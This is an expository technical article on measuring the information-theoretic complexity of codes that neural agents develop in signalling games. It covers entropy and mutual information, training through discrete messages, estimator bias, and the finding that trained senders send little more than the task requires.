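# The information-theoretic complexity of languages that neural agents develop

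## Signalling games, discrete messages and bits

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop while training together on a task because the code helps them do it. Nobody tells them what the messages should mean. In the basic arrangement, a sender sees something and produces a message, and a receiver gets the message and has to act on it. At the start of training the messages carry no useful information. If training succeeds, the receiver acts correctly on things that only the sender has seen, so the messages must carry some information about them. One can measure that information in bits and compare it with the minimum the task requires. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for two small games in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* and found that the codes were nearly as simple as the tasks allowed.

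Researchers study these codes partly to test ideas about how human language began, since no record of its origin survives. They build simulated agents, vary the conditions and look for features of human language in the codes that emerge. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) calls this a "constructive approach" to the origins of language. There is also an engineering motive. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and wrote that a fundamental goal is to build agents that work out for themselves how to communicate with each other and with people. Brandizzi (2023) had put the same goal at the centre of an earlier review, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*. Both reviews argued that language models, which learn from text alone, pick up the statistics of language without its purpose.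 That argument is now dated, since language models now work as agents and researchers play signalling games with them, as *GlossoGen* (2026) recounts. A newer practical use of the codes is as training data. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, tuned a game so that its messages would serve as pretraining text for models of human languages.

### The signalling game

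Nearly all of this work builds on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives the basic form. The world is in one of N states, chosen at random. The sender sees the state and sends one of N messages. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. If the receiver picks it, both players get a reward of 1; otherwise both get 0. Since their rewards are equal, neither player has a reason to mislead the other.

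The messages have no meaning before the game starts. Lewis called a pair of strategies that always succeeds a signalling system. With three states and three messages there are six of them, one for each way of matching messages to states. All six work equally well, and which one the players end up with depends on chance events in their history. Skyrms calls the meaning of the messages purely conventional in this sense. For the same reason, nobody can read an emergent language by inspecting its symbols. The same input may go with symbol 17 after one training run and symbol 402 after the next.

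Players can also get stuck in a pooling equilibrium, where the sender sends the same message whatever the state, and the receiver ignores it and picks the act that suits the most probable state. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With three or more states, there are also partial pooling equilibria. The sender might use one message for state 1, another for both states 2 and 3, and never use the third message. If the states are equally likely, the receiver is right two times out of three. Both kinds of equilibrium can arise even when the players have the same interests. In a standard model of evolution, where strategies that earn more than average spread through a population, Skyrms reports that a non-negligible share of starting points lead to partial pooling even with three equally likely states.

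When there are fewer messages than states, the sender does best by using the same message for some of the states. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) considers a game with three states, three acts and only two messages. The players can be right at most two-thirds of the time, and in simulations simple trial-and-error learners always reached that rate. The sender divided the states into two groups and used one message for each. Much of what follows concerns this kind of grouping, including cases where the sender groups its inputs despite having spare messages.

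Researchers began using neural networks as the players in signalling games around 2016. The state becomes an input x, such as an image or a string of binary digits. The sender network turns x into a probability for each symbol in a vocabulary, the set of available symbols. A message m is either one symbol or a sequence of them. Kharitonov and colleagues used one-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols. The training objective does not refer to the messages' meaning. After training, the experimenters usually make the sender deterministic by having it pick its most probable symbol, so the same input always yields the same message.

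### What the receiver has to do

Experimenters vary the game mostly by changing the receiver's job. In a reconstruction game the receiver has to reproduce the sender's input from the message alone. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, write the sender as a function S and the receiver as a function R, and take as the loss, the number that training tries to make small, the squared distance between the receiver's output and the input:

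$$\lVert R(S(x)) - x \rVert^2$$

Other researchers score the output as right or wrong. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses the attribute-value version of the game, in which the input is a list of values, one for each of several attributes, and a round succeeds only if the receiver recovers the whole list.

In a discrimination game, also called a referential game, the receiver gets the message together with a set of candidates. One candidate is the sender's input and the rest are distractors. The receiver gives each candidate a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right one. This can be a much lighter job than reconstruction. In the best-performing run of Boldt and Mortensen, each input had eleven attributes with six possible values each, so that a full description takes 11 ×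 log₂ 6, or about 28 bits, if all values are equally likely. The receiver only had to pick one candidate out of 24, and pointing to one item among 24 takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. (The sender does not see the distractors, so it needs to send more than 4.6 bits if the receiver is to be right nearly every time, but it can still leave a good deal out.)

In a classification game, the receiver has to name only the class of the input, not the input itself. Kharitonov and colleagues showed the sender an image of two handwritten digits side by side and divided the hundred possible digit pairs into between 2 and 100 classes of equal size. The sender could describe the image and let the receiver work out the class, or work out the class and send its label. In their other game, a reconstruction game, the sender sees an eight-bit number and the receiver already knows some of the bits, so the experimenters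 can set exactly how much information the receiver is missing.

The choice between a discrimination game and a reconstruction game affects which inputs end up sharing a message. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, and the sender has two symbols. It could group the inputs as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or as {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In a discrimination game with randomly drawn distractors, the two codes are equally good, because a distractor shares the target's symbol half the time under either. In a reconstruction game, the first code is better. The receiver's best answers under it are 1.5 and 3.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. Under the second code, the best answer is 2.5 for both symbols and the error is 1.25, the same as with no message.

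Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are on average closer together than two inputs drawn at random. They proved that if the receiver can compute any function, every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent under mild assumptions, but a code can be optimal for discrimination without being semantically consistent. High scores in a discrimination game are therefore weak evidence that inputs sharing a message have a common property that a person would recognise.

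### Counting bits

The two groupings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 differ in what they put together, but both convey the same amount. The measure of amount comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of a variable x is

$$H(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and gives the average number of bits needed to record its value under the best possible encoding. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0.

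Conditional entropy, H(x|m), is the entropy that remains in x, on average, for someone who knows m. If the sender uses symbol a for inputs 1 and 2 and symbol b for 3 and 4, a receiver who gets a still faces two equally likely inputs, so H(x|m) = 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference that knowing the message makes:

$$I(x;m) = H(x) - H(x|m) = H(m) - H(m|x)$$

Here the mutual information I(x;m) is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The second form of the equation gives the same answer. The two symbols are equally frequent, so the message entropy H(m) is 1 bit, and H(m|x) is 0 because the input determines the message. For any deterministic sender, H(m|x) is 0, so the message entropy equals the mutual information. Researchers call I(x;m) the complexity of a code. The table shows the calculations for four codes with the same four inputs, assuming the receiver always makes its best guess.

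| Sender's code | H(m) | H(m\|x) | I(x;m) | Receiver right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a for 1 and 2, b for 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a for 1, b for 2, 3 and 4 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1/2 |
| a for 1 and 2, b for 3 and 4, but the wrong symbol one time in four | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 3/8 |

The second and third codes earn the same reward, though the third is simpler by about a fifth of a bit. So the reward does not determine how complex a code will be, and which of several equally successful codes a pair of networks will reach is an open experimental question. Message entropy alone can mislead when a sender behaves randomly. In the last row, the messages have a full bit of entropy, but most of it is unrelated to the input.

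Processing a variable cannot add information to it. A function can merge two values of x into one but cannot split one value into two, so H(g(x)) ≤ H(x) for any function g. A deterministic sender's messages therefore have at most the entropy of its inputs. Similarly, a receiver that sees only the message cannot produce an output that carries more information about x than the message does. Together, these limits give an upper and a lower bound on the message entropy of any sender-receiver pair that succeeds at its task.

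### Training through a discrete message

Networks learn by adjusting their weights in small steps that lower the loss. Backpropagation finds the direction of each step by multiplying derivatives along the chain from the loss back to the weight. In a signalling game, that chain runs from the loss through the receiver to the message and then into the sender, but it breaks at the message because the symbols are discrete. Suppose the sender picks its most probable symbol, and an adjustment raises that symbol's probability from 0.40 to 0.41. The message stays the same, and so does the loss. A larger adjustment might make another symbol the most probable, and the message would then change abruptly. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for adjusting the sender's weights. Drawing the symbol at random does not help, because a random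 draw has no useful derivative either.

A popular remedy is to make the message temporarily continuous. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for drawing symbol i with probability p_i. For each symbol, draw a random number g_i from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, add it to the natural logarithm of p_i, and pick the symbol with the largest sum. All the randomness now sits in the g_i, outside the network, and only the picking still blocks the derivative. Jang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. With s_i for the sum that belongs to symbol i, that is, s_i = g_i + ln p_i, it reads:

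$$y_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The message is now a list of positive weights y_i that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how even they are. For example, if two symbols have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, the first symbol gets a weight of 0.9997 at τ = 0.1, which is effectively a discrete choice. Its weight falls to 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.52 at τ = 10. At high temperatures the receiver sees a blend of symbols whose proportions can vary continuously, so the message can carry much more information than a single symbol.

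Low temperatures make the gradients vary widely from one sample to the next, so Jang and colleagues recommend starting high and cooling to a small temperature above zero. They also describe a "straight-through" variant, which sends a discrete symbol forward and uses the smooth version only to compute derivatives. Kharitonov and colleagues trained with the blends and switched to single symbols for testing. They also varied the temperature to control how discrete the channel was during training.

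REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, leaves the message discrete and learns by trial and error. The sender draws a message at random from its own probabilities, the pair plays the round, and each weight w then changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log P(m)}{\partial w}$$

where r is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, often the average of recent rewards. If the round went better than the baseline, the message becomes more probable for that input; if it went worse, less probable. Williams proved that with a constant α the average change points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward. The method needs no derivative of the reward at all, only its value.

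But the average may take very many rounds to show through the noise. In 2016 Jang and colleagues compared the methods on a different task, predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half using discrete internal variables. With ten-way variables, Gumbel-Softmax reached a loss of 59.0 and REINFORCE 73.1.

In a signalling game REINFORCE also wastes something. The receiver's computation is perfectly smooth, and there is no need to train it by trial and error just because the sender's is not. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave a general recipe for such mixed systems. One draws the computation as a graph with inputs, ordinary functions and random draws as its nodes. The recipe then yields a substitute loss, and ordinary backpropagation on that loss gives a correct gradient estimate for every weight. For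 a signalling game, where the message is the only random draw, Kharitonov and colleagues write the substitute as the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(o,l) + \mathrm{sg}\left[\mathcal{L}(o,l) - b\right]\,\log P(m)$$

Here o is the receiver's output, l is the correct answer, 𝓛 is the loss, and sg is an instruction to treat the bracketed expression as a constant. The first term trains the receiver with exact derivatives. The second trains the sender as in REINFORCE, with a loss in place of a reward.

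In their 2020 experiments on the number game, Gumbel-Softmax and the stochastic computation graph each succeeded in more than half of the training runs, against roughly a fifth for REINFORCE. The comparison is slightly uneven because the networks trained with the stochastic computation graph and REINFORCE had hidden layers three times as large as those trained with Gumbel-Softmax. In the image game, only Gumbel-Softmax worked consistently, in about 80% of runs.

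Both methods that draw messages at random are also limited because they learn only about messages the sender tries. A sender that settles early on a few symbols stops producing evidence about the others, and the pair may never leave a poor equilibrium. The usual precaution is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of symbol random. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) found that such a bonus improved exploration in reinforcement learning generally by discouraging agents from settling too soon on an inferior routine. The paper credits the idea to work from 1991.

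The entropy bonus raises H(m|x), the randomness of the message for a given input. H(m) can never be lower than H(m|x), so the bonus pushes against low message entropy during training. Any simplicity in the resulting codes therefore arises despite the bonus. Kharitonov and colleagues found that a small bonus was crucial for success and that a large one prevented communication.

### Codes whose messages have parts

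A code whose messages are sequences of symbols is compositional if the meaning of a message follows by a simple rule from the meanings of its parts, and arbitrary if each meaning has its own message but the parts mean nothing. Suppose the inputs are objects in three colours and three shapes, and the messages are two symbols long with a vocabulary of three. There are nine objects and nine possible messages, so there are 362,880 ways to give every object its own message. Only 72 of these use one position for colour and the other for shape. If the objects are equally likely, all 362,880 codes have the same message entropy, log₂ 9 or about 3.17 bits. The measures in the table above therefore cannot detect compositional structure. Detecting it requires a different quantity, such as the length of the shortest description of the code.

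In iterated learning, agents are trained in generations, and each new generation first learns the language of the one before it. A code has to be learnable as well as useful, because whatever the new learners fail to pick up is lost or altered. This tends to favour compositional codes, because a learner who knows the three colour symbols and the three shape symbols can produce all nine messages, while a learner of an arbitrary code has to see all nine.

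## How to measure the information in a message

A receiver often knows part of the answer before any message arrives. In the number game of Kharitonov and colleagues, the message only has to supply those of the eight bits that the receiver cannot see. Write x for the sender's input, v for whatever the receiver sees for itself, m for the message, o for the receiver's output and l for the correct output. If both agents are deterministic, four entropies always stand in the same order:

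$$H(x) \ge H(m) \ge H(m|v) \ge H(o|v)$$

When the pair succeeds, o equals l, so the lower bound becomes H(l|v), the uncertainty about the correct output once v is known. This bound depends only on the task. The message entropy of any successful pair therefore lies between H(l|v) and H(x).

### What each inequality loses

The first inequality holds because the sender computes m from x, so the joint entropy of x and m is H(x). The joint entropy also equals the entropy of m plus the uncertainty about x that remains once m is known. So H(x) = H(m) + H(x|m), and the loss is H(x|m), the detail about the input that the sender leaves out.

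The second inequality holds because extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average. Its two sides differ by H(m) − H(m|v) = I(m;v), the part of the message m that the receiver could have predicted from its own input v.

The third holds because, for any fixed value of v, the receiver's output is a function of the message and so cannot have more entropy than the message. The entropy lost is H(m|o,v), which measures the variation among messages that does not affect the receiver's output.

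For a successful pair, the three losses add up to the whole distance between the two ends:

$$H(x) - H(l|v) = H(x|m) + I(m;v) + H(m|o,v)$$

The first term on the right is a saving. The other two are bits that the sender spends beyond the minimum.

The two games of Kharitonov and colleagues leave room for different kinds of waste. In the number game the receiver has to output the whole number. A deterministic sender's message follows from that number, so the third term is zero and any excess must consist of things the receiver could have predicted. In the image game the receiver has no input of its own, so the second term is zero and any excess must be detail that the receiver disregards. For example, the experimenters labelled each image with its two-digit number modulo the number of classes. With ten classes, the label is simply the right-hand digit. A sender that reports both digits spends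 log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, where 3.32 would do. (The images themselves vary almost without limit, so the ceiling in this game comes from the vocabulary: 1,024 symbols allow at most 10 bits.)

Real pairs of agents occasionally fail, which lowers the limit slightly. Suppose the receiver lacks three bits of the number and gets it right 99 times in 100. By Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate, the message must still have at least 2.89 bits. A measured entropy just under the theoretical minimum for perfect success is therefore not a contradiction.

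### Senders that choose at random

The chain uses H(m) as the measure of what the sender conveys. This is safe for a deterministic sender, whose message entropy equals I(x;m). A stochastic sender can break even the first inequality. Take four equally likely inputs and give each of them four synonyms, from which the sender picks at random. The input has 2 bits of entropy and the message has 4, although the message still conveys only 2 bits about the input. With mutual information in place of entropy, the chain holds again:

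$$H(x) \ge I(x;m) \ge I(x;m|v) \ge I(l;o|v)$$

The right-hand end equals H(l|v) when the pair succeeds. Studies with probabilistic speakers therefore define complexity as mutual information. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies this definition to words for relatives. Complexity then ranges from zero, if one word covers every relative, to the entropy of the relatives, if each has a separate word.

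The random part of a message still takes bits to store or transmit. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes that ordinary coding of a random representation takes H(m|x) bits more than the mutual information. Kharitonov and colleagues avoid the distinction by testing only deterministic senders, so their figures apply to the finished code, not to the noisier messages the receiver learned from.

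### Eight bits, five of them known

Suppose the receiver in the number game knows five of the eight bits. All 256 numbers are equally likely, so H(x) is 8 bits. Each value of the five known bits leaves eight equally likely answers, so H(l|v) is 3 bits. The table gives four codes, each of which lets the receiver succeed every time.

| What the sender transmits | H(m) | Left out, H(x\|m) | Predictable, I(m;v) |
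|---|---|---|---|
| The three hidden bits | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The three hidden bits and one known bit | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The whole number | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Each hidden bit combined with a known bit | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The last code uses exclusive-or, an operation that gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If the hidden bits are 101 and the first three known bits are 011, the sender transmits 110. The receiver combines 110 with 011 in the same way and gets back 101. An eavesdropper who sees only 110 learns nothing about the hidden bits, since all eight combinations remain equally likely. The mutual information between the message and the hidden bits is 0 bits for the eavesdropper and 3 bits for someone who knows v.

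The first and last codes both have the minimum entropy of 3 bits, so measuring entropy cannot distinguish them. With a fixed set of eight symbols, the sender can match symbols to the values of the hidden bits in 8! = 40,320 ways, and it can choose a different matching for each of the 32 values of the known bits. That makes about 10¹⁴⁷ codes with an entropy of 3 bits, and in only 40,320 of them does the message depend on the hidden bits alone. An entropy of 3 bits therefore shows how many bits the sender transmits, but not whether they are the bits the receiver lacks.

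Finding out what a message is about requires comparing it with candidate meanings. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) did this for a code that agents developed while steering a vehicle towards a goal. For each candidate, the test builds the best lookup table from messages to values and measures how much more accurate it is than always guessing the most common value. The table improved accuracy by 17.6 percentage points for the sector containing the goal and by 16.7 for the direction in which to steer. The improvement was 0.3 points for whether the vehicle already pointed the right way, which is within chance. Yet the normalised mutual information for that last candidate was 0.218, close to the 0.232 for the sector, because the normalisation depends on how varied each candidate's values are. The lookup-table test would also miss the exclusive-or code unless the table took account of v.

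### Estimating the number of bits

In the number game, Kharitonov and colleagues compute the entropy exactly. They feed all 256 inputs to the sender, count how often each symbol occurs and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. Most games have too many inputs for this, so researchers have to draw a sample. The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, treats the sample frequencies as if they were the true probabilities.

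Entropy estimated from observed frequencies is too low on average. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is half a bit, while the true entropy is 1 bit. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the general proof. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the frequencies lower the estimate on average, even though the frequencies are right on average.

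The oldest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible symbols and N the number of samples. (The result is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm; one nat is 1.44 bits.) When nobody knows K, a common substitute is the number of distinct symbols in the sample, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes. Here is what happens on average with 256 equally likely messages, whose true entropy is 8 bits:

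| Samples | Plug-in estimate | With the correction, using observed symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.29 | 6.88 |
| 1,000 | 7.80 | 7.98 |
| 10,000 | 7.98 | 8.00 |

With 100 samples, the plug-in estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so it could never have reached 8. The correction helps little, because the average sample contains only about 83 of the 256 messages. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the plug-in estimate is reliable only when samples far outnumber symbols. This matters for claims that a code is simple, because the bias makes codes look simpler than they are. The bias is probably negligible in the image game. If the sender uses 100 symbols and the experimenters test 10,000 image pairs, the estimate is too low by less than 0.01 bits.

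Estimates of the mutual information between a message and another variable are usually too high. Mutual information is a total entropy minus a conditional entropy. Estimates of both entropies tend to be too low, but the conditional one is further off because it rests on fewer samples per case, so the difference comes out too high. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly the gender of Italian nouns is associated with the adjectives people use for them. The estimated mutual information was 20.00% of its maximum with the plug-in estimator and 11.41% with a better one.

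At the extreme, nearly every message in the sample is unique, so each message seems to identify its case perfectly, even if the sender produced it at random. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same problem with labels for the internal states of networks, and reports that the standard corrections do not fix it. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct labels per sample, and how many labels occur only once, so that readers can judge whether to trust an estimate. The same check would suit emergent languages.

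Messages are especially likely to be unique when they are sequences, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Ten symbols and five positions allow 100,000 messages. Kharitonov and colleagues treat a whole sequence as one value of m, so two messages that differ in a single symbol count as different messages. Adding up the entropies of the separate positions would be easier but can overstate the total. If the sender only ever uses "aa" and "bb", equally often, each position has 1 bit of entropy and the sum is 2 bits, but the message has only 1. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi, 2026) offers an estimator that works on whole sequences. The method trains a network to reverse a process that gradually blanks out the elements of a sequence, and computes the mutual information from the probability ratios that the network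 learns.

### Bounds in place of estimates

Sometimes a guaranteed limit is more useful than an estimate. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, set out the usual upper bound. The sender network outputs p(m|x), the probability of each message for a given input, so that part is known. The difficulty lies in p(m), the overall frequency of each message, which requires an average over all inputs. One replaces it with any convenient distribution q(m). Multiplying and dividing by q(m) inside the logarithm gives

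$$I(x;m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(m|x)}{q(m)}\right] - D_{KL}\big(p(m)\,\|\,q(m)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. Dropping it never lowers the right-hand side, so the first term alone is an upper bound, and it is exact when q equals p.

Suppose the sender in the number game transmits the three hidden bits with eight of its 1,024 symbols. If q spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024, the bound is 10 bits, 7 more than the message carries. If q covers only the eight symbols in use, the bound is exactly 3 bits. Training q along with the agents can therefore tighten the bound, which can be added to the loss as a penalty on complexity. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) does this for emergent languages, and *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*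 (2025) derives the same bound for messages between agents that share a map.

A popular lower bound tests whether a message fits its true input better than the other inputs in a batch of K. Poole and colleagues show that this bound can never exceed log K, however much information the message carries. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) met a similar limit in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, when they measured how much of a document's information a language model's summary keeps. On financial reports, their estimate had already levelled off for models with three billion parameters, so it could not be used to tell whether larger models' summaries contained more.

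### Information sent and information used

None of these quantities shows whether the receiver uses the message. Kharitonov and colleagues found this in 2020, when they let the receiver see all eight bits. The minimum was then 0 bits, but the sender's messages carried considerably more information than that, even though the agents otherwise kept close to the minimum.

To test whether the receiver used the messages, the experimenters shuffled them across inputs and paired each receiver input with a message from another number. Shuffling preserves each message's frequency but destroys its connection with the input. Accuracy barely changed, so the receiver had been ignoring the messages. In terms of the chain, the entire message entropy was I(m;v), and nothing in the task acted to reduce it.

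When the receiver knows only k of the 8 bits, shuffling the messages should lower its accuracy, because it has to guess the other 8 − k. The highest accuracy it can then reach is 2^−(8−k), or one in eight with five known bits. (The paper's supplement prints 2^(8−k), which would be a probability above 1.) Kharitonov and colleagues report accuracies very close to this maximum in all configurations. The result also suggests that receivers took the known bits from their own input, because a receiver that copied the whole number from a shuffled message would be right only one time in 256.

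Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, advise against testing trained agents by switching the channel off, for example by replacing each message with zeros. Networks can fail on any input unlike those they trained on, so reward might drop even if the messages had contained nothing useful. Shuffling the messages avoids much of this problem because every message is still familiar. To compare with having no channel at all, Lowe and colleagues recommend training new agents without one.

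A channel can stop carrying information when agents ignore it. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes robots that evolved signals while searching for food. The signal vanished when the experimenters gave every robot the direction of the food. In two out of three runs without that help, the robots evolved a signal that other robots used.

Lowe and colleagues introduced the terms positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if its behaviour changes with the messages it receives. In 2019 they showed that positive signalling can occur with almost no positive listening. In their experiment, two agents played a game in which each chose an action and the pair of actions determined both rewards. The reward tables changed every round,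 both agents could see them, and each agent sent a message before acting. The experimenters measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

In games where each agent had two actions, speaker consistency was 0.29 bits, and one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. The experimenters then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before it reached the other agent. Speaker consistency was again 0.29 bits. This happened because each agent computed its message and its action from the same internal layers. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so the messages also differed by action. With separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.04 bits.

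Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication to measure listening. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action, computed by trying every possible message while holding the situation fixed. A message with no effect should score zero, but in the paper it scores the logarithm of the number of messages, which is 1.386 nats for four messages, so only the excess over this minimum measures influence. The average score in the two-action games was 1.408 nats, an excess of about 0.03 bits, and in 89% of games the score was within 2% of the minimum.

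These agents had little reason to listen, since the reward tables already contained most of what they could learn from a message. The risk that agents ignore messages is smaller in a simple signalling game. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that success in a referential game already depends on a working code. Success in the number game also depends on one whenever at least one bit is hidden, provided accuracy is compared with the right chance level.

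*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) also applies the shuffling test to language models, which in this study pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. On competition mathematics, these messages raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model by 15 percentage points. When the message came from a different problem, 8.33 points of that gain remained. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand, though the sample was only 60 problems.

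### Four quantities called complexity

Papers on emergent language use "complexity" to mean several things, sometimes within a single paper. *SANEmerg* (2026), for example, uses it for both the mutual information between observation and message and a description length. The differences are easiest to see with the nine objects in three colours and three shapes, all equally likely, and a vocabulary of three symbols.

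| Code | H(m), bits | I(x;m), bits | Message length, symbols | Entries needed to write down the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for colour, one for shape | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2 | 6 |
| An arbitrary pair of symbols for each object | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2 | 9 |
| Colour and shape, sent twice | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4 | 6 |
| Colour and shape, then a random symbol | 4.75 | 3.17 | 3 | 6 |

Message entropy measures everything unpredictable in the message, including noise, while mutual information measures only the part that depends on the input. Message length is the number of symbols the sender produces. It caps the entropy, since two symbols from a vocabulary of three can carry at most 2 × log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, but a longer message doesn't necessarily carry more information. The last column counts entries as a crude measure of description length, which is a property of the whole mapping between messages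 and meanings rather than of any single message. A proper description length also counts the bits needed to write down each entry and the rule for combining them, such as "colour first, then shape".

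## Whether trained agents send more than the task requires

Kharitonov and colleagues designed both of their games so that the minimum message entropy can be calculated before training. In the number game, where the receiver already sees k of the eight bits, the minimum is 8 − k bits. In the image game, with N equally large classes, it is log₂ N bits, from 1 bit for 2 classes to 6.64 bits for 100. The training objective does not reward low entropy.

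For each setting of a game, the experimenters trained many pairs of networks with different random starting weights, learning rates, and temperatures or entropy bonuses. They analysed only the pairs that had learned the game, defined as accuracy above 0.99 in the number game and above 0.98 on new images in the image game.

### Entropy close to the minimum

In these 2020 experiments, the successful pairs sent little more information than the task required. In the number game, message entropy rose with each additional bit the receiver lacked. Under all three training methods, it stayed close to 8 − k, the number of bits the receiver lacked, except when no bits were hidden and the receiver ignored the messages. The sender saw the same 256 numbers in every setting, so the differences between the codes must come from what the receiver lacked. A sender that gave each number a symbol at random would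 have a message entropy of about 7.8 bits in every setting.

In the image game, message entropy grew with the number of classes N and tended to stay close to log₂ N, well below the 10 bits the vocabulary allows. The sender seems to have done most of the classifying itself and sent something close to the label.

Kharitonov and colleagues used this result to explain an odd finding from 2018. Bouchacourt and Baroni had trained agents to tell apart pairs of photographs from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. The agents' symbols stood for low-level properties of the images rather than for the categories. Naming one of 500 categories takes about 9 bits, while comparing, say, the average brightness of two images takes only a few. If agents settle on the simplest code that works, experimenters who want a more complex code need a task that requires one.

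### Checks on the result

In the image experiment, entropy still followed the minimum closely after the experimenters added two layers of 400 units to the receiver. They did this to test whether a weak receiver explained the original result. If the receiver can compute very little, the sender has to find the class itself, and this alone would make its code simple. With the larger receiver, entropy was slightly higher on average for three of the seven numbers of classes (2, 10 and 20).

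The size of the vocabulary made little difference either. Vocabularies had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 symbols in the number game and 512, 1,024 or 2,048 in the image game. Agents with many spare symbols mostly left them unused.

With REINFORCE, message entropy tended to be slightly higher when the entropy bonus was larger, though Kharitonov and colleagues noted in a workshop version of the paper that a bonus weight of 0.5 did not fit this pattern. Entropy generally stayed near the minimum even with a strong bonus.

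Message entropy was further above the minimum when messages could be sequences. In this variant of the number game, the sender produced symbols one at a time until it chose a stop symbol or reached a maximum length. The entropy of whole messages again rose with the number of hidden bits, but the excess over the minimum grew as longer messages or larger vocabularies made more messages possible. This matters because most later studies use sequences, as human languages do.

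### The cost of coordinating extra messages

To find out how the codes became simple, Kharitonov and colleagues tracked entropy during training. For each of two training methods and each number of hidden bits from 1 to 8, they picked one successful and one failed run at random. Entropy generally fell towards the minimum when it started above it. When it started below, it rose, and in successful runs it ended at the minimum or slightly above. Some runs started with a more complex code and lost it, so trouble finding complex codes can't be the only reason the codes were simple.

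Their explanation is that extra messages are hard to coordinate. Suppose the receiver lacks one bit. Under the simplest code, it has to learn the meanings of two symbols, each of which arrives in half of the rounds. If the sender instead uses a separate symbol for each of the 256 numbers, each symbol arrives once in 256 rounds, so the receiver gets 1/128 as much practice with it. The receiver also has to relearn a symbol whenever the sender changes how it uses it. Exploration keeps adding messages, and on this account the difficulty of agreeing on them limits their number.

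The evidence for this account is limited. Entropy started above the minimum in only one setting for each training method. In all the others it started below and rose, and training stopped once accuracy reached 0.99. A code that starts simple and gains messages only until the game is solved would end near the minimum even without any pressure against extra messages. Only the few runs in which entropy fell could rule this out, and the paper's example of entropy falling while accuracy held steady or improved comes from a run that eventually failed.

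Analysing only successful pairs raises a related problem. A pair whose messages have too little entropy cannot solve the game, so the selection removes codes below the minimum. It would also remove codes far above the minimum if pairs with many messages usually fail. Successful codes might then be simple because complex ones rarely succeed, rather than because training simplifies them. The failed runs had entropies both above and below those of the successful ones, which counts against a strong effect of this kind, but the experimenters inspected only one failed run per setting and method. The problem is most serious for REINFORCE, because about four in five of its runs failed.

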